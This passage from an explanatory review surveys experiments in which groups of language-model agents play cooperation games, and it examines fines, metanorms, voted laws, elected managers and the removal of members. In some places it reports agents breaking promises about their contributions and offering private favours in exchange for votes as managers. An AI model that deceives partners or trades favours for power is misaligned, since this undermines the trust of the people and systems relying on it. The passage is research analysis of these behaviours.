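|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

Frequent fines explain Gemini's loss. A fine of x units destroys 3x, with x coming from the donor and 2x from the recipient, and Gemini agents imposed one in every seventh encounter. The Claude result is harder to interpret. Vallinder and Hughes ran the game twice in each generation, so five runs contain about 7,200 encounters, and 0.06% of those is roughly four fines, too few to have changed behavior much. The threat of fines may have encouraged cooperation, as it seems to have done in Zurich, where contributions jumped before anyone had imposed a fine. Each agent's prompt also included a reminder that others might punish it.

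More Claude runs developed cooperation when fines were available, but this could also be due to chance. Without fines, three of the five runs succeeded, and those three happened to have more generous first generations. Average first-generation donations were 50%, 53% and 54% in the runs that succeeded and 44% and 47% in the runs that failed. With only five runs in each version, a few generous first generations could account for the difference.

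In the pairwise game, a donor can also punish by giving less. Giving x fewer units lowers the recipient's payoff by 2x, the same as spending x on a fine, but the donor keeps the x. Even a vengeful donor should therefore stop giving before it starts fining, and the strategies that Claude agents wrote by the tenth generation did cut donations to stingy partners. In a public goods game, an agent can't single out one member this way, because holding back its contribution hurts every member equally. Experimenters added fines to public goods games for this reason, which limits what the donor game can show about fines in those games.

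### Punishing those who fail to punish

In 1992 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson published a mathematical model in which punishment keeps large groups cooperating. Cooperation depends on players they called moralists, who punish both free-riders and anyone who fails to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had earlier used the term metanorm for a rule that those who fail to punish should be punished themselves. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model with agents running on Llama-3-70B in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*.

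Their agents play the diner's dilemma. Four agents agree to split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders either a budget meal or a premium one that it would prefer. Most of the extra cost of a premium meal falls on the other three, so ordering it is a form of free-riding. Eight agents in two groups of four played ten rounds. The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies:

- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes anyone who does not.
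- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the premium meal until somebody punishes it, then switches for good.
- A moralist orders the budget meal and punishes free-riders, those who let free-riders off, and those who let non-punishers off.

Punishing costs the punisher k and the target p. The effect of the metanorm is easiest to see in one group of four, leaving the meals aside and allowing each punisher one fine per target:

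| Strategy | No moralist, p = 3, k = 1 | One moralist, p = 3, k = 1 | One moralist, p = 6, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant cooperator | −6 | −6 | −12 |
| Easy-going cooperator | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Cooperator-punisher | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| Moralist | – | −3 | −3 |

In the first column, two cooperator-punishers fine the free-rider, and the easy-going cooperator does better than they do by leaving the punishment to them (second-order free-riding). When the group includes a moralist, the easy-going cooperator no longer has this advantage over the moralist. The cooperator-punisher does worst of the three cooperative strategies because the moralist fines it for failing to punish the easy-going cooperator. At the higher penalty, the moralist does clearly better than everyone else.

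After each round, an agent compared its earnings with those of a randomly chosen agent and might copy the other's strategy. A formula set the probability of copying at 50% if the two had earned the same, 73% if the other had earned one unit more, and 95% if it had earned three more. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting populations, each under three penalty settings.

| Penalty | Two reluctant cooperators among eight | Three reluctant cooperators among eight |
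|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators took over by round two | Reluctant cooperators took over |
| p = 3, k = 1 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers | All moralists |
| p = 6, k = 1 | All moralists, quickly | Moralists and cooperator-punishers |

Llama apparently set penalties too low to make free-riding unprofitable when it chose the costs itself. With stated prices, the free-riding strategy disappeared in all four runs. Some populations never settled on a single strategy because, once nobody orders the premium meal, there is nobody to punish. Moralists and cooperator-punishers then earn the same, and each is equally likely to copy the other.

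Much of this may not be a finding about language models. Llama followed its assigned ordering strategy every time, and copying followed a formula, so the experiment mostly confirms that the model can carry out written instructions within Boyd and Richerson's mathematics. Each cell in the table comes from a single run. Since every population contained moralists from the start, it is unknown whether ordinary punishers would have made enforcement work without the metanorm.

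### Fishers who vote on a limit

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, left more decisions to the models. Ten agents fish from a lake that can hold 300 units of fish. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to that effort and to the remaining stock. An agent must eat a fixed amount every round and dies if its balance falls below zero. Unlike GovSim's agents, these agents are not told how their catches affect later stocks and must infer this from what happens.

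Each agent sees what a few randomly chosen neighbours did and how well they are doing, so it can monitor them and learn from the successful ones. It may then name one villager to punish. At the end of the round, every agent revises its personal principle and proposes a village policy in ordinary language. All the agents vote, and the program shows them the winning policy in the next round. In one such run, groups of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model, started with a policy of full effort, cut it to 0.6 by round 10, and by round 50 had settled on 0.6 to 0.65, with penalties for anyone outside that range. GPT-4o groups didn't get down to 0.6 until about round 30.

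Gupta and colleagues compared seven models over at most 50 rounds, with ten runs per condition, and then removed parts of the system for three of them. A run ended when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved. Groups that could neither learn from neighbours nor vote lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 overall. Groups that could only learn from neighbours lasted 17.6, and groups that could only vote lasted 27.1. Voting on a common rule helped most, and copying successful neighbours may have hurt, since the most successful neighbour is often the one overfishing. But voting alone did little for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

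In this game, which allowed punishment, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, was the best of the seven models at sustaining the fishery when the fish regrew quickly. Its groups often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups tended to end near round 30. When the fish regrew slowly, most models failed early whatever principles they started with. Some groups failed because they fished too little. Agents told to be altruistic caught so few fish that one of them starved.

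Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of removing punishment only on simple rule-following programs used in place of language models. Those programs used up the fish faster when punishment was turned off at round 15. The researchers never turned it off for the language models, so the survival times above can't be attributed to it. The parameters listed for the simulations also set the cost of punishing at zero and the penalty at 10. With these settings, agents don't have to decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to punish others, which is the choice that makes enforcement difficult.

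### Rules without fines

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) tests whether models include costly fines when they can write the rules of a game. The players are six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning-trained OpenAI model. In their public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds, the pot grows by a factor of 1.5, and each token spent on a fine removes 3 from the player fined. Every ten rounds, the program eliminates the poorest player.

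Some groups played without extra rules. Others started with a blank constitution, and every ten rounds each member could propose two amendments for a majority vote. A third set received a constitution that the researchers had produced with an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the rules and the program kept the versions that scored best. Its rules were to contribute all 10 tokens every round and to spend one token fining anyone who gave less.

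The self-governing groups never adopted or proposed a rule under which players pay to fine each other, in ten runs of this game or in 20 runs of two others, a gridworld and a trading market. They wrote minimum contributions, sharing schemes and appeals to fairness instead. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a group is reluctant to legislate sanctions against its own members. But their examples of self-written rules include a 5% penalty for low contributions, so the agents were not against all penalties.

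The researchers scored each group on productivity and survival and subtracted points for free-riding. The maximum score was about 0.60. They then reran the game with smaller factors, using the same constitution found in the search.

| Factor on the pot | No rules | Rules written by the group | Rules from the search, with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
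| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When contributions are multiplied by 1.5, the constitution with fines wins easily. When the factor is 0.75, each contributed token shrinks to three quarters of a token, so there is no dilemma and a group does best by keeping its tokens. Groups that wrote their own rules could see the factor and adjusted to it. Groups under the constitution with fines kept contributing and fining as instructed, and ended up with the lowest score. Boyd and Richerson anticipated this problem in the title of their 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

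The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because the winning constitution also ordered everyone to contribute everything. The players may simply have obeyed that order, and would have done so without the fines. Testing a constitution with the order but no fines would have shown whether this was the case.

### Laws that the program carries out

Agents that are reluctant to fine one another may still accept a penalty that is applied automatically. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) gave agents in the GovSim fishery the power to make binding law. After fishing, five agents discuss the situation, and any of them may propose a rule written as a short computer program. The system tests the rule on a copy of the game, shows the agents its immediate effects, and puts it to a majority vote. A law that passes runs automatically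 every round. It can cap catches, tax and redistribute savings, or remove an agent from the game. If an agent catches more than its cap, the program takes back the whole excess unless a law sets a lower rate.

Each agent needs seven tons of fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, five times each, in three versions of the lake. In the abundant version, the lake can supply 50 tons a round indefinitely, and the five agents need 35. In the second, the supply declines to 32.5 tons, which is survivable only if the agents save early on. In the third, it declines to 28 tons, enough for four agents but not for five. The comparison groups could talk but not pass laws. A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, and agents removed by law did not count as starved.

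| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining, just enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Declining, too little for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Same, with extended reasoning | – | 27.5% |
| Same, with one agent making all laws | – | 15.0% |
| Same, with 100 tons in a common treasury | – | 27.5% |

The 22.5-point gain under abundance is based on 40 runs with laws and 40 without. In 12 matched pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in three only the group without laws did. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). Five of the eight models did better with laws. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, which is nearly half of the net gain, while Mistral Small 4 did worse.

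The laws may not have worked by stopping overfishing, since groups took more than the sustainable amount in about a fifth of rounds with or without them. But catches were somewhat more equal with laws, which leaves fewer agents below the seven tons they need. The laws also had little flagrant greed to prevent, because single agents almost never took more than the whole group's sustainable share.

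*Restitution Over Deterrence* adds one greedy outsider to a similar fishery, and the stock falls to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure from the others. When a majority vote can return the offender's catch to the lake at once, outcomes improve by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. As in Rehm's laws, the penalty undoes the gain from overfishing, takes nothing from the voters, and returns the fish to the common stock.

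### Voting members out

The power to make laws did not help when the lake could feed only four agents, because the agents often proposed the available remedy, removing a member, but rarely passed it. Across the three lakes, they wrote 2,171 valid proposals. Catch limits made up 46.6% of these and passed 35.4% of the time. Proposals whose preview named an agent for removal made up 16.9% and passed 1.6% of the time.

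Removal wasn't necessarily a sanction. Nearly all the removal laws named no agents in their code and selected them only when the program ran. Some of the examples Rehm prints select agents by position in a list or by time in the game rather than by conduct. Voters also had good grounds for rejecting many of these laws. In the harshest lake, 91 of the 118 proposals that named victims would have removed two or more agents, even though a full lake could have fed four.

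Rehm then took one law from the games and had the models vote on versions of it. When the preview showed that a named agent would be removed at once, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When the agent would be removed only if the stock later fell to 10 tons, 54.7% were in favour, even though two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their reasons. Agents were more willing to approve a harsh rule when it would not immediately harm anyone. This may also explain why catch limits pass so easily, since nobody has broken them at the time of the vote.

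In a separate set of ballots, support for removing another agent fell by 28 points when a note said that removal requires a documented violation, public evidence and a warning. The proposal met none of those conditions. Support fell by only 10 points when a note said that the removed agent would die. Agents' willingness to be removed themselves depended heavily on framing. In the harshest lake, it was 91% after a note praising sacrifice for the community and 2.5% after one urging self-interest.

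Extended reasoning made the groups more willing to enforce, the opposite of what Li and Shirado's free-riding results would suggest. With reasoning on, 62% of proposals in the harshest lake passed, up from 24%, and agents approved 47 of 156 removal laws, compared with 5 of 147 without it. In all 11 successes, the groups removed members. They removed too many, though, and the runs that reached round 12 ended with about two agents alive on average, in a lake that could support four. With a treasury, the surviving groups had more than four members, and ten of the 11 successes kept all five by sharing out the reserve.

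### Elected managers and visible punishment

A group can also hand enforcement to one member. In August 2026, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues did this in a public goods game (*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*). Five agents receive 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, and the pot is multiplied by 1.6. One of them, the manager, sees what each member gave, while the others see only the total. The manager may spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on fines and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from the member fined or gives 3 to the member rewarded.

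The game's payoffs favour enforcement. An agent gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, but the manager can spend five tokens on a fine that takes away 15. The manager can make free-riding unprofitable for two agents at once. If a fined agent contributes 20 tokens in the next round, the manager's share rises by 6.4, more than the five spent on the fine. No one else has to pay for fines, so the other members cannot leave that expense to one another.

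The headline result concerns groups of Grok 3. Without a manager they gave something in 16% of decisions, and with one they did so in 100%. Groups of Qwen Plus rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating. But the groups with managers could also send messages, and the groups without could not. Messages alone raised Grok to 95% and Qwen to 62%. The manager therefore added about five points for Grok and made no consistent difference for Qwen. (Any contribution above zero counts as cooperation here, so the percentages flatter stingy groups.)

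Mixed groups provide a fairer test because they could talk in both conditions. They also fill a gap left by Li and Shirado, whose contributors could not sanction the free-riders among them. Seyedin and colleagues formed groups of five from six models, leaving out a different model each time. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated in 99% to 100% of decisions. Without one, the mix that excluded Qwen stayed at 99.5%, while the five that included it fell to between 80.5% and 90%. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. However, four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing throughout without a manager. Having a manager seems to raise cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the mixes with Qwen, but each mix had only two runs without a manager.

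Managers may have this effect without punishing anyone. In another experiment, a permanent manager from one model supervised four workers from another. Qwen workers cooperated in 91% to 95% of decisions under managers from Claude, Grok and GPT-4o, and none of those managers spent any tokens on fines or rewards. The threat of fines may have been enough, or the managers' messages and example may have persuaded the workers.

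Seyedin and colleagues also varied who learned about a fine. Fines were public, known only to the target, or anonymous, meaning that the target saw a loss without a source or a reason. They measured how often agents broke promises about their contributions. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none when fines were public and between 2.0% and 4.3% when fines were anonymous. Qwen broke about 21% in both cases, and DeepSeek-V3 broke none in any condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 4.2% when fines were public, 11.3% when only the target knew, and 7.3% when fines were anonymous. These differences are small, come from five runs without error estimates, and concern honesty, not the amount contributed. Targets of anonymous fines could also infer the source, since only the manager could impose a fine.

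Elections every five rounds were meant to make managers answer to the group, but they hardly did. Groups made up of a single model never replaced a manager in 27 elections, mostly because several challengers split the opposing vote. Mixed groups replaced the manager in 4 of 48 elections, with Claude and Grok alternating as manager. When the job paid five extra tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private favours for votes, which Claude and Qwen had already been doing without the extra pay. The agents kept 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to the end.

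## The view that sanctions do not act on language models as they act on people

The students in Zurich contributed far more when they could fine one another. Two studies from 2026 gave language models almost the same game, and contributions mostly stayed level or fell when fines were available. In both studies, ordinary members had to pay to fine others, a problem that appointed managers and self-executing laws avoid.

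The result probably doesn't extend to language models in general. Both studies used small models, most of which already contributed generously without fines. In one study, the agents chose their contributions without having read that fines existed. A later study of newer models found that fines raised contributions, as they do among people.

### Twelve small models with and without fines

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, introduced SILICA, a set of five well-known experiments for groups of language-model agents, each with a published human result for comparison. Bin Tareaf ran it on twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download), all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In the public goods game, four agents play ten rounds. Each agent receives 20 points per round, and the return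 on each contributed point is 0.4. In the version with fines, an agent can spend up to 10 points fining each of the other members, and each point spent removes 3 points from the member fined.

Final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could test the difference. The largest drop was 0.53 of the endowment, or almost 11 points out of 20. The typical model bought fines in 97% of its runs. Its agents each spent 2.5 points per round on fines and lost another 7.5, on average, to fines from others. Full cooperation is worth 12 points a round more than no cooperation, so the fines use up most of what the group could gain. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost money the same way in the donor game.

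The models that spent the most on fines had the largest falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. (A value of −1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites.) Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never bought a fine, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of models respond to punishment in the opposite way to groups of people. The correlation is consistent with that conclusion, but it would also appear if falling contributions led to fines, because members of a group with more free-riders have more to punish. The two models that never fined provide little evidence, since the game with fines available plays out much like the game without them if nobody buys one.

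### Contributions that begin like people's

These models' behavior without fines is the more serious difficulty. Each figure below is a share of the endowment, and the last row gives the human values Bin Tareaf used for comparison.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.53 | 0.79 |
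| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests to decide which of the eleven models match people. An ordinary significance test can miss a real difference when the data are noisy, whereas an equivalence test requires evidence that the two are close. A model passed if the 90% confidence interval for the gap between model and people lay between −10% and +10% of the endowment, a margin fixed before the first run. Eight models passed in round 1 and none passed in round 10.

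People start by contributing about half of their endowment and give less over time, and fines help by stopping this decline. Among the eleven models, seven gave more over time without fines, three did not change, and only Qwen3-32B showed the decline that fines are supposed to stop. Eight models finished at 0.78 of their endowment or above, so fines could have raised their contributions by at most 0.22 but could have lowered them by far more. A fall of 0.53 is possible only in a group that was giving more than half of its endowment, which is much more than people give by the last round.

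The SILICA result shows that fines can damage cooperation that was doing well without them, which matters to anyone who adds fines to a group of agents as a precaution. It is weak evidence about whether fines could rescue a failing group.

### Changes that should make no difference

SILICA also reruns each game with one detail changed. Some changes affect only the form of the prompt, such as listing the two actions in the opposite order. Others change its content, for example by giving the agent a self-interested persona or asking it to reason step by step. Changes of form shifted behavior significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes of content did so in 56 of 111.

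A few of the shifts were very large. Reversing the order of the actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points, from every round to almost none. Li and Shirado found a smaller drop with GPT-4o. In the public goods game, presenting the persona as a table raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21% of the endowment, although the table added no information.

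The effect of fines may be just as fragile. Bin Tareaf does not report whether it holds under the same changes, and grades it as exploratory, like almost everything else in the study. The result also excludes reasoning-trained models, because the only one on the list completed only one run of the public goods game.

### One family of models at six sizes

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a smaller drop using Qwen 2.5, a family of conventional models from Alibaba, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The game again broadly followed the Zurich one, with a fine that cost 1 token and removed 3. Teo ran 24 groups of four in each condition to match a human sample from St. Gallen.

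| Model size | Final contribution without fines | With fines | Change | Targeting slope | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

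Teo reports that people's contributions rose by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. Only the largest model had room to increase its contributions that much. The other sizes had room for a smaller increase, but no model showed any. The six drops are small, averaging about 1.6 tokens, and have no error estimates, but chance alone would seldom produce six changes in the same direction.

The targeting slope measures whom the agents fined. It is the slope of a line that predicts a member's punishment from their contribution. Where fines work, the slope should be negative, because low contributors are punished most. For the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models it was clearly positive, so the agents fined generous members more heavily.

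If the slope of 0.62 is measured in fine tokens, each extra token contributed brought 0.62 more fine tokens, which took away about 1.9 tokens. The contributor was already losing 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, so the fines made free-riding far more profitable. For the largest model, at 32B, the slope was −0.25. By the same arithmetic, each extra token it contributed saved it 0.75 tokens in fines, slightly more than the 0.6 it lost. Contributing had therefore become profitable on average for this model, but its contributions still did not rise.

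### Antisocial punishment in people

Fining generous members is also common among people. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world and found that this antisocial punishment was widespread. Participants in some places punished only low contributors, while those in others punished high contributors just as much. In some groups, antisocial punishment was strong enough to cancel the benefit of fines altogether. It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

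The rise of 12 tokens therefore comes from people in places where fines work well. Models whose contributions do not respond to fines differ from the students in Zurich but resemble some of the other participants. A fall in contributions of half the endowment is harder to match with human behavior.

Revenge for earlier fines is one explanation for the human pattern. Teo looked for this in the models by correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlations lay between −0.13 and 0.12, so there was almost no sign of retaliation. At 1.5B and 14B, the agents already fined high contributors in round one, when there was nothing to avenge. The 7B model is a less clear case. Its slope was −0.54 in round one and 0.54 over the whole game, so it began by fining low contributors and later fined high contributors. Teo regards the targeting results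 as too unstable to be conclusive.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, found similarly poorly targeted punishment with four other models. They ran the Zurich game with fines in 268 configurations, each combining a model with particular prompt wordings. In their standard version, 52% of punishment fell on members who were already giving at least their group's average, roughly what random choice would produce. Members who had just been fined were no more likely than anyone else to contribute in the next round. Agents contributed something in 88.6% of decisions in the first three rounds but only 79.2% in the last three, whereas people who can fine each other keep contributing.

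Liu and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's profile saying that the agent was willing to spend to make a point, even at a cost to itself. Acts of punishment rose by 15.6 per game from a baseline of 6.7. The share of decisions in which agents contributed fell by 2.7 percentage points, but the average contribution rose by 1.45 tokens, so whether more punishment helped depends on the measure. The added sentence may also have encouraged spending in general, including on the shared pot. A different sentence, which told agents to give about what they expected from others, raised the share of contributing decisions by 12 percentage points while punishment fell. All 1,608 games in the study included fines, so the study can't show whether contributions would have declined faster without them.

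### Four names for one fine

The word "punishment" may itself make the agents less cooperative. Teo tested this by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing only the prompt's name for the fine. The figures are final-round contributions in tokens.

| Model size | No fines | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
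| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

The harshest word produced the lowest contributions in the 7B model but the highest at the other three sizes. Teo concludes that the drop comes from the economic cost of fines and has little to do with the word's connotations.

But the labels made a bigger difference than that conclusion suggests. At 14B, the drop was 2.2 tokens with "deduction", the label used in the main comparison, but 6.6 with "points". At 7B, the "fee" version ended slightly above the game without fines, so the sign of that model's result depends on the label. At 7B, 14B and 32B, the gap between the best and worst labels is larger than the drop in the main comparison. Either the label changed how much the agents fined, or these numbers are quite noisy.

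### What the agents knew about the fines

Fines can raise contributions by deterrence, which requires players to know about them in advance, or by teaching players who have paid one. In Zurich, the threat of a fine alone accounted for part of the increase.

Deterrence could not work in Teo's game because each agent chose its contribution as if nobody could fine it. The study prints every prompt that the agents received. The contribution prompts explain the endowment, the return on the pot and that the same four players stay together for ten rounds, but they do not mention fines. An agent read about fines only afterwards, in a separate prompt that listed the round's contributions and gave it the option to punish. Other researchers do announce the fines. The rules in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) include the punishment stage, and the agents of Guzman Piedrahita and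 colleagues read about sanctions when they choose an institution.

The fines also had little chance to teach the agents anything. The history in the contribution prompt lists past contributions and the agent's own earnings, but not fines. In the printed example, the earnings are exactly what the pot pays, with nothing subtracted. If the program did subtract fines in the punishment games, an agent would have seen an unexplained loss. Where generous members lost the most, they could reasonably have concluded that contributing lowered their earnings, and given less. If the program did not subtract fines, the agents had the same information with and without them, and the differences in the table are due to chance.

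The lack of retaliation has the same explanation. The prompt for punishment decisions does not include whether anyone has punished the agent before, so any model, and probably any person, would show a correlation near zero between punishment received and punishment given.

Another fault is in how the fines were recorded. The agents answered in free text, and the program recorded a fine of zero when it could not find a number in an answer. Teo points out that the recorded amount of punishment is therefore a minimum, and argues that the slopes and correlations are largely unaffected. But zeros scattered at random among real fines would pull both measures towards zero, so the true targeting may have been more lopsided than the table suggests, in either direction.

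Together, these problems mean that Teo's fining result provides little evidence about how models respond to a fine they know about. The problems don't affect the SILICA results, which come from a separate program.

### A fixed style of play

Teo also proposes a reason why a model might ignore fines, based mostly on games without fines. It draws on level-k theory, which grades players by how many steps ahead they think. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A level-0 player picks without strategy, around 50. A level-1 player expects that and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22. The average first guess among people is about 37.

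On this account, a model identifies the kind of game it is in and keeps to a level of play that its training has associated with that kind of game, whatever the others do. Teo offers two main pieces of evidence. First, contributions in the game without fines rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, while those of the St. Gallen participants fell by 0.91. Second, the 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt said that the game would continue with 80% probability after each round than when it said the game had ten rounds. A note that the current round was the last made almost no difference, which suggests that the model responded to the type of game and not to its position in it.

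Another of Teo's tests, however, shows that the 32B model can adjust to others. When the prompt stated what the other three would give, the model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for every extra token from them, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Teo argues that the model doesn't use this ability from round to round, but level contributions don't prove that. Four copies of an agent that gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 of the others' average contribution would stay at 10 indefinitely if they started there, even though each reacts to the others in every round.

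### The collective-risk game

Separating the two possibilities requires partners who behave differently from the model. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models, each larger or newer than Qwen 2.5, with such partners. Their game has no fines. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units towards a common target of 120. If the group falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining savings with probability p.

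If the players split the payment equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Paying is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half. In the original human experiment, half of the groups reached the target when p was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B paid about as much at zero risk, when there was nothing to prevent, and Grok 4.20 paid 37. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk. When asked separately, several models identified which choice earned more at a given risk, but they kept paying the same amount. These results fit the view that the models retrieve a style of play rather than recalculate it.

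Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players who always paid 0, always paid 2 or always paid 4. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments, and risk explained at most 5%. GPT-5.6 Luna cut its payments to 8.5 units with partners who gave nothing and to 4.5 with partners who gave the maximum. Claude and Gemini almost entirely stopped paying once the outcome was settled. Qwen3-235B, by contrast, paid about 30 units in groups where nobody else paid anything, including 12 after the target was out of reach.

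The claim that models do not update on what others do is therefore false for most of this panel. The narrower claim that they are insensitive to the size of the stakes still holds, but it depends on the instructions. Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk when the instructions included a sentence saying that only their own cash mattered. Huynh and colleagues treat every explanation, including habits from training, as a hypothesis.

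The way some models end a game is better evidence for retrieval. In the collective-risk game, Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round, even when its usual 2 units would have saved the group. In SILICA's prisoner's dilemma with altered payoffs, where cooperating is always the better choice, Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final ones. Both results look like the textbook last-round defection, reproduced in situations where there was no reason for it. Surprisingly, Teo's models did not show this pattern.

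A fine changes the stakes through what other players do. A model that ignores how a fine affects its payoff may still give more when the rest of its group does, so these results do not show whether to expect fines to raise or lower contributions.

### Newer models that respond to fines

The strongest evidence against this view comes from *Bias Cascade*, in which Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce 30 classic social experiments with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One experiment was the public goods game, played by four agents over five rounds, with and without fines. Each model played it with five different sets of agents.

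Final contributions were higher with fines in 90% of the 40 comparisons and lower in none. The average difference grew from 0.07 of the endowment in round one to 0.37 in round four, and was 0.35 in the last round. The small initial difference suggests that the threat of fines alone raised contributions less than it did in Zurich, and that the agents learned from fines or from each other. In one game without fines, contributions fell from 0.46 of the endowment to zero over the five rounds. In the matching game with fines, they rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and stayed there, with no further punishment needed after the first.

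Agents in that game had the human problem of collapsing contributions, and the same remedy worked. Most of the SILICA models could not show this because their contributions never collapsed. The newer models may also be better at the game. Zheng and colleagues also gave every agent a personality profile, with an age and education level, taken from a survey of real people, which makes the members of a group less alike than copies of one model. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) found that agents needed both individual personas and the ability to reason about what others think to reproduce a human result on third-party punishment. But an agent with a profile is playing a person, and its response to a fine may reflect what the model has learned about people more than how the model would act as itself.

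The same models did not reproduce every result on sanctions and institutions. Rewards between members raised contributions in 72.5% of comparisons and lowered them in 25%. In a task based on the Erfurt experiment, letting agents choose their group had the same effect as in people 45% of the time and the opposite effect 52.5% of the time.

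## The view that binding agreements and managed reporting work better than peer fines

Peer fines depend on players who will give up some of their own score to impose them and who choose the right targets. Language models have often failed to do one or the other. Some researchers therefore change the rules of the game so that cooperating maximizes an agent's own score. In a large comparison from 2026, agents secured 80% of the possible gain from cooperation when they could sign binding contracts, compared with 7% when left to themselves. Another 2026 study let agents report violations to a central program, which decided whom to remove.

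Neither study included peer fines, so the claim that these arrangements work better rests on a theoretical argument about why fines should fail and on comparisons between separate experiments.

### Why a fine can be an empty threat

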